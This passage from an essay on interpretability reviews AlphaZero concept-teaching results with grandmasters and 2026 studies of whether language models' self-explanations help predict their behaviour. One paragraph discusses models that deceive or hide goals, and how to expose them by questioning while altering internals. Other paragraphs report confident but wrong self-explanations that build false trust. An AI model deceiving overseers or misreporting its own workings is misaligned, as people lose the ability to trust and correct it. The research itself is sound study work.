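This selection removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty check then removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping concepts that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. About 1.7% of the candidates passed both stages. The students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

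Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles, studied its solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

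Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied random positions.

Such a comparison would need many more players. Suppose ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games had produced half the gain, bringing the success rate to 36%. Researchers would need about 310 puzzle attempts in each group, or 26 grandmasters with 12 puzzles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 36% and 47%. Players of this strength are rare, so a controlled study would probably have to use weaker players or easier concepts.

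The study also provides a real case in which people seem to learn from a machine they don't fully understand. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, which made it worth giving up the queen later. A strong player can follow this plan, and the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. But Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with others on the same concept, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture it.

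A network can also play well without organising a position as people do. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different grandmaster-level network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its best play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Those layers may still encode the concepts in a form that the method missed, but readable moves alone would not reveal which concepts the network uses.

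### Models that teach people about themselves

Language models can talk about their own behaviour, so perhaps they could do this teaching themselves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In a long conversation, the model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, volunteer useful information, and help the user understand the model better. A model might explain, for example, that it prefers answers in flowery language. Researchers could then show the user new answers and ask which ones the model would rate highly.

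Harootonian and colleagues found that language models can adapt their teaching to a student's knowledge in a task with connected circles. But the models were given the correct map of the circles. A model that explains itself may have no correct account of its own workings to draw on, so its explanation could be persuasive and wrong.

Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers produce grammatical sentences but struggle to state the rules. They reply that the user and the model can work out the reasons together if the user asks what the model would do in particular hypothetical cases. This should work best if someone also runs those cases. For example, the mushroom network's prediction about a death cap on a table is weak evidence until the network has classified such a photograph.

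Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to learn from them. For high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they recommend methods that examine the network directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while switching off or strengthening parts of it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what these changes reveal, and the same procedure could also expose honest mistakes.

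A third objection is that a conversation leaves no explanation for others to inspect. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can write a summary at the end, which the user can check and improve. People can share this summary, but a different conversation might have led to a different one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this dependence on the conversation's path makes it hard to reproduce the result or isolate causes. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge the difficulty, and suggest using language models in place of human users for quick tests, while keeping the education of real people as the final goal.

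### Tests of self-explanation from 2026

Several studies in 2026 tested whether a model's explanations of itself help others predict its behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common design. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related question. The predictor then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its first answer. The improvement between the two guesses measures how much the explanation helped.

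An explanation can be good in this sense even if the behaviour it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but people could tell from an accurate explanation when the model will refuse too much or too little.

The results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped other models predict the behaviour of every model tested. These explanations also contained information that an outside observer could not supply, which suggests that the models have some self-knowledge.

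*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported less favourable results for explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The two studies' results may differ partly because *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used structured cases, such as heart-disease records. Identifying which entry in a record mattered may be easier for a model than explaining a strange answer to an open question.

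People can also be the predictors, as they were alongside language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Using people adds the risk that a persuasive explanation will make them more confident in their predictions without making the predictions any better.

Explanations can also lead people to trust a model's answers when they shouldn't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to think its answer was correct. People who found the reasoning unhelpful trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can predict.

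### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of interpretability through teaching needs new learners who took no part in training the teacher or selecting its examples. Otherwise, the teacher may succeed by using a code that works only for the original learners. Some of the new learners must be people, because separately trained networks can share patterns that people overlook. *Self-CTRL* proposes training models to give explanations from which a simulator can predict their behaviour. These explanations would also need to be tested with people and with simulators that were not used in training.

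The learners should predict what the agent will do in held-out cases, which were not part of the lesson. Researchers should score these predictions against what the agent does, even when the agent is wrong. The grandmasters' answers were scored against AlphaZero's moves, but those moves are usually excellent, so a player could match more of them just by getting better at chess. A test therefore needs enough cases where the agent's answer differs from a sensible person's, and researchers should report the results for those cases separately. They should also record how confident the learners are, to see whether they know when their predictions are unreliable.

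Correct predictions of behaviour would not show that learners understand how the agent works inside. To test that understanding, learners could predict what happens when researchers change something inside the agent. For example, people who believe the mushroom network relies on cap shape should expect its answers to stay the same when researchers suppress its internal signals for tables and trees.

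Finally, the test needs to compare the agent's chosen examples with ordinary ones. One group would study the chosen examples, and another would study the same number of random cases, with the agent's answers attached, for the same length of time. A third group would see no examples, to show how well people do using only their own expectations. For the mushroom network, people might well learn more about the agent from the random cases. The four typical photographs it chooses never show that the background matters, whereas four random photographs would include at least one with an unusual background about 19% of the time.
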